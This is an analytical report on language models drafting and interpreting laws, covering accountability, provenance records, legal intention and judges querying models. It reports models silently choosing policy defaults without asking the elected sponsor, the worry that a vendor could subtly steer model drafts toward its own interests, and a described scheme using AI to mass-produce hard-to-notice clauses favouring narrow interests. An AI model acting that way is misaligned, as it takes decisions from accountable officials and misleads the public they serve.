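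Their legal argument has a similar limit. When Congress delegates rulemaking power, constitutional doctrine requires it to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the use of that power. Coglianese and Lai think an automated rulemaking system would pass this test, and might even make government more accountable, because its designers have to state its goal with mathematical precision. Users of a chatbot don't have to state a goal at all. When Spell asked a chatbot to rewrite DeKalb County's rules for Kingsland, he set no target for noise or water use, but he got standards for both. Coglianese and Lai are right that officials can correct one shared algorithm more easily than they can retrain a large staff, but a shared model can also give the same bad default to every city that uses it.

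Coglianese has since been more cautious about language models. He told McQue that a model can help a lawmaker produce a first draft but can't supply the policy judgment that makes a law effective and fair, because it only predicts a sensible next word. But we can't tell how good a model's analysis can be just from the fact that it produces text this way. He also suggested, more usefully, asking trained people and models to find errors in the same draft legislation and comparing the results.

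The comparison with lobbyists has a different problem, because people can identify a lobbyist and ask questions. A 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data from schoolchildren's online services appealed to education advocates who cared about privacy. Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms, according to Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*. Anyone who knows that knows whom to question and which clauses to check closely. A clause from a chatbot comes with no such information. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who heads the consultancy Good Tech Advisory, told McQue that nobody can hold AI to account, because it can't explain why it put those words in that sentence. A model will offer reasons if asked, but those reasons are newly generated text and may have little to do with how the clause came about.

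People on Torres's side can fairly reply that many human ghostwriters also escape questioning. Schneier on Security notes that North Dakota requires lobbying reports only once a year, by which time the legislature has probably made its decision, and that nine states don't require lobbyists to report their pay. Torres's side can add that there is always a sponsor to question, and that a member who can't explain paragraph (c) has failed at the job, whoever wrote it.

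Making the adopter answer works when the sponsor knows the text well, but less well for the other people who vote. The Kingsland council member who praised the data centre rules did not know who had put them together. As one of the adopters, that member answered for a reference to a nonexistent zoning district, and had no way of knowing that the error may have come from another county's proposal. This approach settles whom to blame but does little to help anyone find out what happened.

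### Some decisions must stay with people

Krell wants to write a limit of this kind into California's constitution. She planned to introduce an amendment on 7 December 2026, the opening day of the new legislative session. It would make a law invalid if AI had "replaced" human decisions in making it. The amendment needs two-thirds of each house (54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate), then majority approval in a statewide vote. The governor cannot veto constitutional amendments. The next regular statewide election is in 2028.

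An ordinary statute would hardly be enough, because a legislature can override it by passing a new one, including one that a chatbot wrote. The amendment would also let Californians vote in a referendum on whether AI should create their laws. Firth-Butterfield complained to McQue that AI is starting to create laws "without actually agreeing that AI should create our laws".

The word "replaced" appears to allow AI in research and first drafts, so long as people make the decisions. But Torres would say that people already make the decisions every time a legislature votes, and would ask why it should matter how the text was written if someone with authority adopts it and answers for it.

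Keith Swisher, of the University of Arizona's law school, answers on moral grounds. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Swisher on the Moral Gaps in Legal Machines*, 2026), he argues that AI cannot make moral judgments because it lacks moral relations and legal ethics. He is writing about machines that might replace judges and lawyers. His argument applies only partly to legislation, because a draft law, unlike a judge's ruling, needs a vote before it takes effect. It applies more strongly when that vote is close to a formality.

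A more practical answer is that people make many of their decisions while drafting, so those who don't draft may not think those decisions through. The Next Web reports that Wade Ballou, who led the US House's drafting office from 2016 to 2024, thinks AI has trouble choosing between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant when a bill hands out money. That choice determines who gets the money. A $1,000 deduction saves someone in the 37% tax bracket $370 and someone in the 12% bracket $120. A $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 to both if they owe at least that much tax. Someone who owes no tax gets nothing from either, unless the credit is refundable, so a grant may be better if the money is for the poorest households.

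A human drafter who doesn't know which option the sponsor wants has to ask whom the money is for. A model may pick one without asking, leaving the sponsor with a finished draft and no reason to notice that there was a choice. Current models may handle the tax code better than Ballou allows, and a careful user can tell a model to ask before it chooses. But a model that chooses on its own takes the decision away from the elected sponsor, even if it always picks the best option.

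Calo is relaxed about AI drafting in general, but he has a related worry. He told McQue that models learn from existing laws, so lawmakers who rely on them may save a little time but follow past practice when it would be better to depart from it.

Relying on AI could also erode drafting skills. Junior lawyers learn to draft by doing it, so if offices give that work to AI and hire fewer juniors, in ten years they may have nobody experienced enough to check what the AI produces. Monique Priestley, the Vermont representative who regularly uses language models, told McQue that replacing entry-level attorneys could damage the legal system, and called it "very cannibalistic".

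The evidence for this is thin so far. In the House drafting office, average experience has fallen by 22% since the Congress of 2019–20, and 58% of the attorneys have served for less than a decade, according to The Next Web. The drop comes from hiring, not AI, since the number of attorneys rose by 59% over the same period and new hires bring down the average. Charlotte Lee, who helped to design one of the office's own tools, told Politico that its lawyers can't use commercially available AI for drafting. But they have to repair other people's AI drafts, and many of them are still learning the craft. The argument is weaker in places that never had the skill, such as Vermont, where legislators have no offices or paid staff.

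For regulations, some limits of this kind may already be law. Jordan Ascher, policy counsel at Governing for Impact, argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that agencies have duties that only people can carry out. Agencies must consider the relevant factors, respond to public comments and keep an open mind on the important points. He argues that an agency that only proofreads and signs a model's output has done none of these, so the rule would be open to challenge even if its text contained no mistakes. He calls the argument reasonable but untested. It draws on older court decisions about mathematical models, in which judges insisted that responsibility for policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer".

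Coglianese and Lai read the same body of law and find no inherent barrier to AI in government, even for some systems that fully replace human judgment. The two sides' views conflict on rules that nobody at the agency thought through, and the question can arise even when an agency keeps some human judgment. Public Citizen describes a planned version of SweetREX, the US government's deregulation tool, that could choose regulations to cut, draft the proposed rule, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. The agency would decide whether to require human approval. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), Ascher writes that federal agencies have tried to undo swaths of regulation with "barely any human oversight".

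Calo objects that the line in Krell's amendment would be hard to define, and that it would be hard to prove anyone had crossed it. The known cases support him on the first point. When Rosário kept the billing waiver, it is unclear whether the model had replaced a human decision or made a suggestion that a human accepted. Each "yes" that Spell typed for the backflow package was a decision of a sort. In Arizona, two chambers and a governor approved the model's definition of a deepfake.

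Proof would be even harder. Federal courts and many state courts accept the signed official text as proof that a legislature passed it properly, and decline to look into how it got there. Legislators can often refuse to testify about how they reached their votes. AI-detection software gives weak evidence about legal boilerplate, as the dispute in Fulton County showed. Anyone who lost a vote would have a new ground for a lawsuit, and a successful suit would harm people who had relied on the law and had no say in how it was written.

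Supporters of a limit can answer some of this. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day, and a limit with hard borderline cases can still have clear ones, such as a text that no official read before the vote. A sponsor who might lose a whole law over its drafting would also have good reason to keep notes. Alternatively, supporters could choose a line that is easier to find. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* proposes that agencies limit models according to the kinds of error they make, how likely an error is in a given task, and how serious its consequences would be. An agency could apply this test before it starts. But the test would let a model make any decision that it makes well enough, and Swisher (and probably Krell) would object to a machine making the decision even if it decided well.

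### A trail back to the source

Joanna Bryson calls for systems that people can audit and own, and her concern is with the vendor as much as the user. She told Stokel-Walker that AI models are fragile foundations for a democratic process, because an outage, a sudden change to the model or pressure from the vendor could alter decisions that depend on it. A council that drafts with a commercial chatbot can get different default terms in March than it got in February because of an update that nobody at the council knew about, so questioning the council members would not reveal the cause.

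Vendors also have their own interests, and lawmakers are now using AI companies' products to help write laws about those companies. Priestley told McQue she was seriously concerned that a company could subtly steer its model's drafts towards its own policy interests. She was surprised when a model she asked about the harms of AI gave her evidence that AI is risky. That answer is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence of how the same model would word an exemption in a liability bill.

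Coglianese and Lai argue that courts distrust the delegation of public power to private bodies mainly because those bodies may act in their own interest, whereas an algorithm optimises for whatever objective its operators set. They add that the operators must act responsibly and under active government oversight. Their argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because the vendor sets much of the model's behaviour and a city using a free account oversees none of it.

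Ruth Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, a British organisation that studies Parliament, would begin with declarations. Speaking about AI that sorts responses to public consultations, she told Stokel-Walker that there must be some transparency about "what will be declared when and how in the process". The British government said that its Consult tool had grouped more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking. That is less than 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample. A minister who reads the summary cannot know how many responses a person read unless someone declares it.

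Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make the most detailed argument for tracing. They worry about microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small, hard-to-notice provisions that benefit a narrow interest. McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform, that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments had gone directly into amendments, and that contributions from those groups to senators on the committee raised the amendments' chances of passing.

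Schneier and Sanders describe in Schneier on Security how AI could do this in bulk. A language model trained on past amendments would write many small changes to a bill and estimate, for each one, whether a human reader would notice that it matters. An economic model would then calculate what each change is worth to the client. Another system, built on past votes and contributions, would pick which legislators to approach and the pressure most likely to move them. Human lobbyists would still have to visit the legislators and supply the money.

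Some invented figures show why low cost matters so much here. Suppose a clause would be worth $2 million to a company and has a 1% chance of passing in any one legislature. The expected gain is $20,000, so paying lobbyists $50,000 to prepare it isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the company can try the clause in 100 state and local legislatures for the same $50,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

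In 2023 Schneier and Sanders called lobbyists' use of such tools hypothetical and expected the economic estimates to be the hard part. Language models have since become much better at the writing. Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists bringing AI-drafted amendments to committees, where the text could pass without a lawyer's review, but she knew of no example.

If it did happen, neither of the other views would offer much protection. Torres would hold the sponsor responsible, but the sponsor may not know what the clause does. Krell's amendment might not apply, since a human lobbyist chose the clause and human legislators voted for it. Schneier and Sanders expect lobbyists to refine what the machine produces, and they think nobody will be able to detect such mixed drafts from the text alone. They therefore propose smaller bills in place of giant must-pass ones, more time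 between an amendment and the vote, and a duty on lobbyists to publish, within days, what they asked for and why. These disclosures would trace the interest behind a clause, while Bryson's approach would trace the system that worded it, which is the record a city manager would need if no lobbyist were involved.

*AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on Schneier on Security, accepts AI drafting and approves of the way Rosário used ChatGPT, but says he should have told the council before it voted. Its greater concern is that AI could let powerful people dictate separate treatment for thousands of special cases, and hide some of it.

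Tracing of this kind depends on a provenance record, which shows the model, prompts, source documents and human edits that produced a text. Existing law may already require one for regulations. A post on Notice & Comment argues that an agency using a language model in rulemaking must explain how it chose the model, how it prompted it, how it validated the output and why it considers the results reliable, because courts have long required the same for mathematical models. An agency would probably answer that the public can't check a pollution model's number without the method, while anyone can read and judge the reasons a language model produces. That is a decent argument for a clause with an obvious purpose, but it is much weaker for a number such as a 500-foot setback, because someone must have had a basis for choosing it.

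Critics of record-keeping can object that it is expensive and that probably nobody will read the records. Spell manages one small city, and his 1,974 ChatGPT sessions would take more than 160 hours to read at five minutes each. A large agency could produce far more. Most of the records would concern texts that never caused any trouble.

Confidentiality is the more serious problem. The House drafting office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, according to The Next Web, while members introduced 10,564, so at least 19,930 drafts were never introduced. Some were surely ideas that a member considered and dropped, and members would stop trying out ideas if the public could read every prompt. Prompts can also contain a constituent's medical history or a negotiating position. Some of the governments that Hsieh asked for chat logs refused on grounds of legal privilege. If offices had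 to disclose everything, some staff would probably move to private accounts on their own phones. The official record would then be worse than none, because people would trust it even though it was incomplete.

Most of these objections apply much more to publishing the records than to keeping them. An office could keep the file for each adopted text and open it only to a court, an auditor or an investigating committee when there is a dispute. It could delete the files for abandoned drafts. Storing text costs very little, and a file that nobody has read for five years is still useful if a clause then fails. Kingsland is the best evidence for this. Nobody read the logs until a reporter asked for them, and they then showed where the ordinance had come from and how the city had described its mistake. The logs survived by luck, in a free account whose owner was willing to share them.

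A full record can show that the prompt left out a figure and that the model supplied one, but not why the model wrote 30 days instead of 60. To find out whether a vendor's model tends to favour landlords, for example, investigators would need to test the model itself, and the vendor may have replaced it by then.

### What would settle the disagreement

Some of the dispute is about facts that could be measured. Torres's rule works much as it always has if sponsors usually notice the choices a model has made for them. Otherwise, they are answering for decisions they never knew about. Coglianese's case needs evidence that models make fewer or less prejudiced choices than the interns and lobbyists they replace, and that evidence has to come from drafting tasks, not bail decisions. In a few years, researchers will be able to test the worry about lost skill by comparing lawyers who learned to draft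 with AI against lawyers who learned without it. The case for records depends on whether anyone opens them when something goes wrong.

Other parts are legal questions that courts or voters will have to settle. They include whether an agency can satisfy its duty to give reasons by adopting reasons written by a model, and whether legislators' privilege covers their prompts. If California adopts Krell's amendment, its judges will have to examine how an enacted text was produced, which many courts refuse to do, and decide how much human thought a law needs to count as a law.

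## Does a law need a human author's intention

Krell's amendment would make human decisions a condition of valid law in California. Some legal philosophers think a similar condition already holds everywhere, because a law has to express what a lawmaker meant. If they are right, a clause that a chatbot composed and nobody read may not be law, and even if it is, a court may have no intended meaning to look for when the words are unclear.

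### Raz on authority and intention

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directive then replaces their judgement on the matter it covers. For example, skippers in a busy harbour will have fewer collisions if they all follow the harbour master's rule about which side to pass on than if each decides afresh at every meeting.

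In a 1985 essay, Raz set two conditions that a directive must meet to have authority. First, people must be able to tell what the directive is without reopening the question it settles. A rule telling skippers to "pass on whichever side is best" fails this condition because they still have to work out which side is best. Second, the directive must be, or be presented as, someone's view of how people should behave.

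Raz applied similar reasoning to legislation. As Rabanos and Spaić summarize him, a legal authority makes law only through an act that expresses its intention to make that law, or to make that text count as law. Readers of a deliberately made law should then look for what the lawmaker intended, since it makes little sense to give a legislature the power to decide and then ignore its decision. *Telepathic Law* argues more strictly that a court makes law without constitutional authority if it gives a federal statute a meaning that Congress did not intend.

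Raz required little of the individual legislator. A member who votes yes knows that the text will become law and that courts will read it by their usual conventions. That member intends to enact the text as understood under those conventions, and can do so without having read most of it.

### Rabanos and Spaić's case for law without an author

Rabanos and Spaić ask whether AI can make law, leaving aside whether it should. They begin with the common view that a law is an artefact, something somebody makes on purpose. On that view, creating a law and interpreting it both require intention. The literary critic Stanley Fish holds that even the shapes c, a, t are a word only for a reader who assumes somebody meant them.

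They separate three intentions that legal writers often treat as one. A legislator can intend to make a law (type intention), to make this law with these words (token intention), and to change what people do (causal intention). A country may pass a statute only to satisfy an international organisation, without caring whether anyone behaves differently. A professor may choose every word of a sample statute for students without intending to make a law.

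They next claim that language models have no intentions at all. They cite ChatGPT's denial that it has any, which they admit is poor evidence, and a 2023 review that found no AI system of the time to be conscious. This is the weakest step in their argument. Intention and consciousness are different things, and one account they mention treats intention as commitment to a plan. Their evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, and models have since become much better at carrying out long plans. Someone who accepts the plan account could reasonably say that a current model has some intentions.

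Whether a model can mean something by a clause it drafts matters little, because even if it could, it would have no more power to legislate than a lobbyist has, and its meaning would bind nobody.

At least one legislature has enacted text written by a model, and courts will have to interpret it. If law requires intention and models have none, such text cannot be law. Rabanos and Spaić see two ways to avoid this conclusion. Either the intention behind the text comes from people, or law never required intention.

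They test the idea of borrowing a human's intention in three situations. When a model supplies research and some passages, the human drafter intends to make a law and chooses much of the wording, but nobody composed the model's passages with a meaning in mind. Human review might make up for that. When a person writes only the prompt, that person intends to make a law and change behaviour, but nobody meant the particular words. They put the Porto Alegre ordinance in this group, although the council's own drafters revised it. When an AI makes rules without any prompt, there is no human intention to borrow. So borrowing can explain why a prompted text counts as law, but it doesn't give a court an author's meaning for the words.

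Some philosophers hold that use can settle what an artefact is for, whatever its maker intended, so a text that people use as law is law. Karl Olivecrona, a Swedish legal philosopher, called legal rules "independent imperatives". Unlike a sergeant's order, which depends on the sergeant, a statute works because it went through a procedure and came out with the label "law". The Italian philosopher Francesca Poggi thinks that a legislature can jointly intend to approve a text but has no joint intention about its meaning. Readers assume one anyway, and legal practice depends on the assumption.

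Rabanos and Spaić conclude from these views that a model's output can be law in all three situations, as long as people use it as law. Judges then settle its meaning by choosing among the readings the words allow, as they already do with statutes people wrote.

Rabanos and Spaić finish with a story. A tribe without formal rules finds a book of commands and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chief settles disputes by the book. Then someone discovers a thousand cats in the woods, jumping on a thousand typewriters, and a person who collects and binds whatever makes sense. The discoverer runs home to announce that law is dead. Rabanos and Spaić think this is a mistake, and it is hard to disagree. The chief still has the same book, and nobody has a reason to undo his earlier rulings.

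But the tribe's members held a meeting and meant to adopt the book, so the story shows that a law doesn't need its drafter's intention but leaves open whether it needs an adopter's. The story would settle that question only if the cats' rules bound a tribe that had never decided to accept them. A council or legislature voted on every known AI-drafted law, so none of them settles it either. Raz could also accept that a law doesn't need its drafter's intention, because a legislature that votes for a chatbot's text presents it as its own view of how people should behave.

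### Whether a vote is enough

Legislators can adopt a law with little scrutiny. *I Voted for What?* (2019) doubts that the 357 representatives, 98 senators and one president who approved the Patriot Act in October 2001 had all carefully read it and the statutes it amended. Ontario's legislature must vote on a bill three times, but occasionally holds all three votes within minutes.

If a law were valid only when the legislators who adopted it had read it, much existing legislation would be invalid, as would the chatbot's. Most theorists require less. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, American theorists of most schools concede at most that legislators have a minimal intention to make law when they vote. Richard Ekins, an Oxford law professor, goes further. He holds, according to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, that the legislature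 intends what the bill proposes, and that the members' own aims for it don't affect its content. That view would apply equally to a clause drafted by a model and one drafted by a lawyer. It helps less when the clause is ambiguous, because then what the bill proposes is unclear.

Another solution is to attribute an intention to the legislature whether or not any member had it. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* warns that without a legislature that intends something, statutes would resemble the chance pattern of bones in a shaman's ritual. An attributed intention lets readers interpret an AI-drafted law, but it cannot be evidence of what the law means, because the readers supplied it.

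*Congress.AI*, a post on The New Digest, a blog about classical legal thought, considers when a vote is not enough to make a text law. In its example, a congressman tells a staffer to add something on a minor topic to a large bill and doesn't want to see it. The staffer types one sentence into an AI program and pastes in the dozen pages that come back. Both houses pass the bill and the president signs it, but nobody has read those pages. When the author asked on social media whether the pages were law, many people thought they obviously were, because the Constitution requires passage by both houses and presentment to the president, and the bill had both.

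The author is unconvinced and turns to Thomas Aquinas, who defined law as an "ordinance of reason for the common good", made by whoever has care of the community, and promulgated. The author argues that a clause a lobbyist wrote and nobody read is at least the product of some human's reason, unlike the staffer's dozen pages. But a lobbyist doesn't have care of the community and may be working against it, so a clause that only a lobbyist thought through also looks defective on Aquinas's definition. The definition supports a complaint about unread law in general, and AI adds little to that complaint.

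One commenter argued in reply to the post that deciding to legislate, choosing the subject and writing the prompt are all acts of human judgement. This is persuasive for the commenter's example, a prompt asking for an amendment that adopts a particular judge's dissent, but much less so for a one-sentence prompt that names a topic.

The post also has an extreme version, in which each member's personal AI drafts, argues and votes. In that version no member acts to adopt the law, so even Raz's minimal intention is missing, unless switching on the AI counts as voting for everything it later supports. The lazy congressman's bill is an easier case, because federal courts don't look behind the signed text and would very probably treat the dozen pages as law. The author doesn't ask courts to strike them down, and would prefer that Congress itself prohibit unchecked AI drafting. Until it does, a judge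 may have to decide what the dozen pages mean.

### A clause that nobody discussed

Suppose a state's housing act contains this invented sentence:

> A landlord may not charge a tenant for repairs or inspections that the tenant did not request.

Suppose a law bars landlords from charging for "repairs or inspections that the tenant did not request." A staffer got the clause from an AI model, and no legislator discussed it. A tenant reports a broken boiler, and the landlord fixes it and sends a bill for $200. If "that the tenant did not request" applies to repairs as well as inspections, the clause doesn't forbid the bill, because the tenant asked for the repair. If it applies only to inspections, landlords can never charge for repairs and the tenant owes nothing.

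The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* identifies a disagreement more basic than the one over method, about what legal interpreters are trying to find. Textualists look for what the enacted words would convey to a reasonable reader, whatever the lawmakers had in mind, while intentionalists look for what the lawmakers meant to convey or achieve. According to *Beyond Legislative Intent* (2024), many scholars hold it as an "article of faith" that legislative intentions determine what a statute means.

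A textualist can start interpreting the boiler clause without knowing who wrote it. Two traditional rules of thumb conflict here. Under the last-antecedent canon, a qualifier applies only to the nearest item, which is inspections. Under the series-qualifier canon, a qualifier after a list of parallel items applies to all of them, including repairs. The rest of the act may resolve the conflict. If another section makes landlords keep the heating working at their own expense, a right to bill for a boiler repair would make little sense. A textualist can also consult dictionaries, ordinary usage and decisions on similar clauses.

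AI drafting slightly weakens some of this evidence. Courts often assume that a statute uses a word in one sense throughout and contains no wasted words. These assumptions suit a text written by one careful drafter. They fit poorly when a model pads clauses with boilerplate, but they were already inaccurate for statutes shaped by several committees and lobbyists. Larry Alexander, an intentionalist whose work Rabanos and Spaić discuss, argues that textualists already rely on an author when they use context and avoid absurd results. A textualist can reply that an imaginary author is enough for both purposes.

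The intentionalist has less evidence because no committee report, debate or sponsor's statement discusses the clause. There may still be evidence about the act as a whole. If members told stories about landlords who billed for invented repairs, the landlord in the boiler case has the better argument. If the stories were about tenants who went without heat because they couldn't afford a repair, the tenant does. If nobody told any stories, the intentionalist falls back on Raz's minimal intention, which was to enact the text as courts would ordinarily read it. The two methods then use nearly the same evidence, unless the intentionalist is willing to look at what the staffer typed.

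### The prompt as evidence

Suppose the chat survives, and the prompt was "Add something to stop landlords billing tenants for repairs they never asked for". The prompt fits the landlord's reading very well, since it is aimed at repairs that tenants didn't want. That doesn't settle whether a court should use it.

Courts have argued for decades over legislative history, the reports and debates that a bill leaves behind. The legal scholar Lawrence Solan lists the usual objections: nobody enacted these records, they often conflict, people may plant remarks in them to influence judges, and they don't represent the views of every member. These objections apply more strongly to a prompt. A prompt comes from one employee and may stay in a private account, whereas a committee report comes from elected members, and the others can usually read it before they vote. A staffer who wanted to help landlords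 could also plant evidence in seconds by adding a paragraph of explanation to the chat after finishing the draft.

Textualists will therefore reject the prompt as evidence of what the legislature meant. Most intentionalists should reject it too, because it records what a staffer wanted and the staffer isn't the lawmaker. The answer changes if the sponsor attaches the prompt to the bill and members have it in front of them when they vote. It then works like an explanatory note, and courts that read such notes could read it. English courts draw a similar line. Since *Pepper v Hart* in 1992 they have been able to consult a minister's clear statement to Parliament about an ambiguous provision, but a minister's private chat would not qualify. (Treaty law gives drafting records a more formal role.)

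The model's comments deserve even less weight. If the staffer asked what the clause meant and the model answered that it banned charges for all repairs, the court learns only what the staffer had read before pasting the clause in, and another run might have produced the opposite answer.

Logs are much better evidence of where words came from. A judge puzzled by Kingsland's "heavy industrial" zone could check the term against the county proposal that Spell had pasted in. American courts sometimes correct an obvious slip in a statute, and a log can help confirm the error. If a model adapted another state's statute, a court could also use the log to identify that statute and look up earlier decisions on the same words. A textualist could accept that use, since the decisions are public and the log only points to them.

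### When the judge asks a model too

The landlord's lawyer might suggest asking a language model what the clause means, as a shortcut. Judge Kevin Newsom, a textualist on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, proposed in 2024 that courts consider doing this. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), describe how he arrived at the proposal and report the results of repeating some of the best-known experiments.

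One question in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then asked whether the trampoline qualified. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes. The court decided the case without settling the point, and Newsom described the experiment in a separate opinion. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording varied, but the answers consistently defined restraint as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or a device. The court still applied the heavier sentencing rule for restraint to a robber who had only pointed a gun at a cashier.

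Newsom's main reason is that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so their output should reflect how ordinary people use words. He also thinks the method is fairly open, because a judge who consults a model can publish the exact question and answer, while judges who use dictionaries can pick the one they prefer and rarely explain their choice. He wants models to inform the judge's reading, with the judge still making the decision.

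The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already named the idea "generative interpretation" in an article about contracts. They propose using models to find the ordinary meaning of a term in context, measure how ambiguous it is and fill gaps in what the parties agreed. Newsom asks the model short questions, but Arbel and Hoffman often give it the whole contract. Courts also have older tools for unclear contracts, such as interpreting them against the party that drafted them.

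One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is *Famiglio*, a dispute over a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to when someone filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to an OpenAI model and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next word of its answer, which were 94.72% for "second" and 0.68% for "first". They say they aren't proposing robot judges, but they call this approach "good enough" for many cases that now use more expensive methods.

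OpenAI had retired the model by the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat this, so they gave its successor the same material under otherwise identical conditions. The successor favoured "first" by more than two to one. The result also depended on the exact phrasing of the answer. With GPT-3.5, "first" was twice as likely as "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing".

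They also posed the question as multiple choice and swapped the order of the options. A model that based its answer on the contract should pick a different letter after the swap.

| Model | Chance of "A" when A is the first filing | Chance of "A" when A is the second filing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 100% |

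Three of these models preferred A whatever it stood for. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the Claude 3 models, chose the second filing both times. An early version of GPT-3.5 was the only other model of the eight tested to do the same. That exception is in a footnote but deserves more attention, because it suggests that better models are less easily swayed by the order. But GPT-4 Turbo, which also seemed less sensitive to order, was affected by the spouses' names. It went straight to the second filing 18% of the time when Mark was paying Jennie and 49% when Jennie was paying Mark.

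The trampoline result was fragile too. Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 and got a no. They traced the difference to the wording of the model's first answer, which becomes part of the prompt for the second. If the definition of landscaping ended its list of examples with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no rose by 71.4%. If the definition included the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio fell by 29.8%. To an English speaker, neither change would affect whether a trampoline counts as landscaping.

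Some of the choices are harder for a judge to see. Arbel and Hoffman asked whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers man-made floods. Models represent text as long lists of numbers that work like map coordinates, with similar texts usually close together. Using ten models, they measured how far the policy clause lay from various natural and man-made causes. The two kinds were mixed together, which they took as support for including man-made floods. Grimmelmann and colleagues kept the data, the models and the distance measure, but changed the reference point and the way of putting the models on a common scale. The four combinations gave four different results, and changing both choices separated natural from man-made causes.

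Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is no safer. Grimmelmann and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete a rating out of 100 without giving it anything to rate, and about half of its answers were 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60.

These are old models, and a current one would probably do better on the swapped options. Repeating a question many times, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, and varying its wording would expose much of the instability that remains. The other objection applies to better models too, because a steady answer might still be a poor measure of what people understand. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that playing the whole training text to a tortoise would not make it an authority on English. Models do use words well, but in the hard cases competent speakers disagree, and fluent writing is weak evidence of how many people would call a trampoline landscaping. To find that out, researchers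 need to compare models' answers with those of many readers, over many clauses. A judge's own sense of a word has rarely passed such a test either, although a judge has to give reasons and a higher court can reject them.

### The same model as drafter and reader

Suppose the judge in the boiler case happens to ask the same model that wrote the clause, and its answer favours the landlord. The clause and the answer appear to support each other. Grimmelmann and colleagues did not test this, so what follows is an inference from how models work.

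The model produced those words because they tend to go with a certain idea in its training text. When the judge asks the model what the words mean, it is likely to answer with that idea because of the same associations. Although the match strongly suggests that the model is consistent, it is poor evidence that a tenant would read the clause the same way. Textualists should be especially wary of it, because they decline to ask a human drafter what a clause was supposed to mean.

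Agreement between two readers is stronger evidence when they work independently. Suppose each picks the ordinary meaning of a phrase with two possible meanings 80% of the time. If they work independently and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If the second always repeats the first, it stays at 80%. Arbel and Hoffman advise judges to check one company's model against another's, which should help. But companies train their models on similar text, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed on option A for no good reason.

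The judge may not be able to consult the same model. The model that produced Arbel and Hoffman's 94.72% figure was unavailable within about a year of their article. A later model may have been trained on news stories about the dispute, or on thousands of leases that landlords rewrote after the act passed. Most textualists want the meaning at the time of enactment, which would be hard to separate from the influence of these later texts.

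Researchers could measure the effect by having a model draft several hundred ambiguous clauses from known instructions, then asking that model, a rival company's model and a large group of tenants and landlords what each clause means. If the drafting model's readings match the instructions much more often than the people's do, a court that consults it is learning about the model's habits, and the tenant with the boiler could lose the case on a reading few tenants would have recognised.

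## Does human review catch the errors

A careful reader could have noticed before the vote that the boiler clause had two meanings, and saved the landlord and the tenant a lawsuit. Nearly everyone who accepts AI drafting counts on such a reader. Norma Torres expects members of Congress and their staff to stand behind every bill they introduce, and Lee Spell says that a human reviews every Kingsland ordinance. Courts expect the same of people who file documents. New York judges can now adopt a model rule under which anyone who used AI on a filing must "carefully review" it, and their signature certifies that they did.

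Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds that New York's rules and guidance on legal AI repeatedly call for evidence that nobody has, such as error rates, and then rely on training, checklists and careful review instead. To know whether review works, we'd need to know how often a tool fails, how much harm the failures do, and how often somebody catches them in time. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often tools fail.

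### The House drafting office

The lawyers in the US House's Office of the Legislative Counsel are among the most expert reviewers a bill can have. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) relied on eight officials with past or present ties to the office, and described a large number of AI-written proposals, many full of errors. Other outlets repeated its claim that the lawyers spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would writing the bill from scratch. That claim came from one unnamed person who has advised the office on technology, with no count of hours to support it.

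Warren Burke, who heads the office, was more careful in his testimony of March 2026. He wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, according to The Next Web. He added that text from outside the office, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. On that account, outside text in general creates extra work, and AI adds to it by letting many more people produce such text.

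Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, reported a 72% rise in requests for legislation, but that figure covers only the first 60 days of a two-year Congress. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* repeated it in a story about AI without mentioning the period. In March 2026, Burke testified that requests had risen by 5.7% over the first 13 months.

| Requests received | Congress of 2023–24 | Congress of 2025–26 | Change |
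|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
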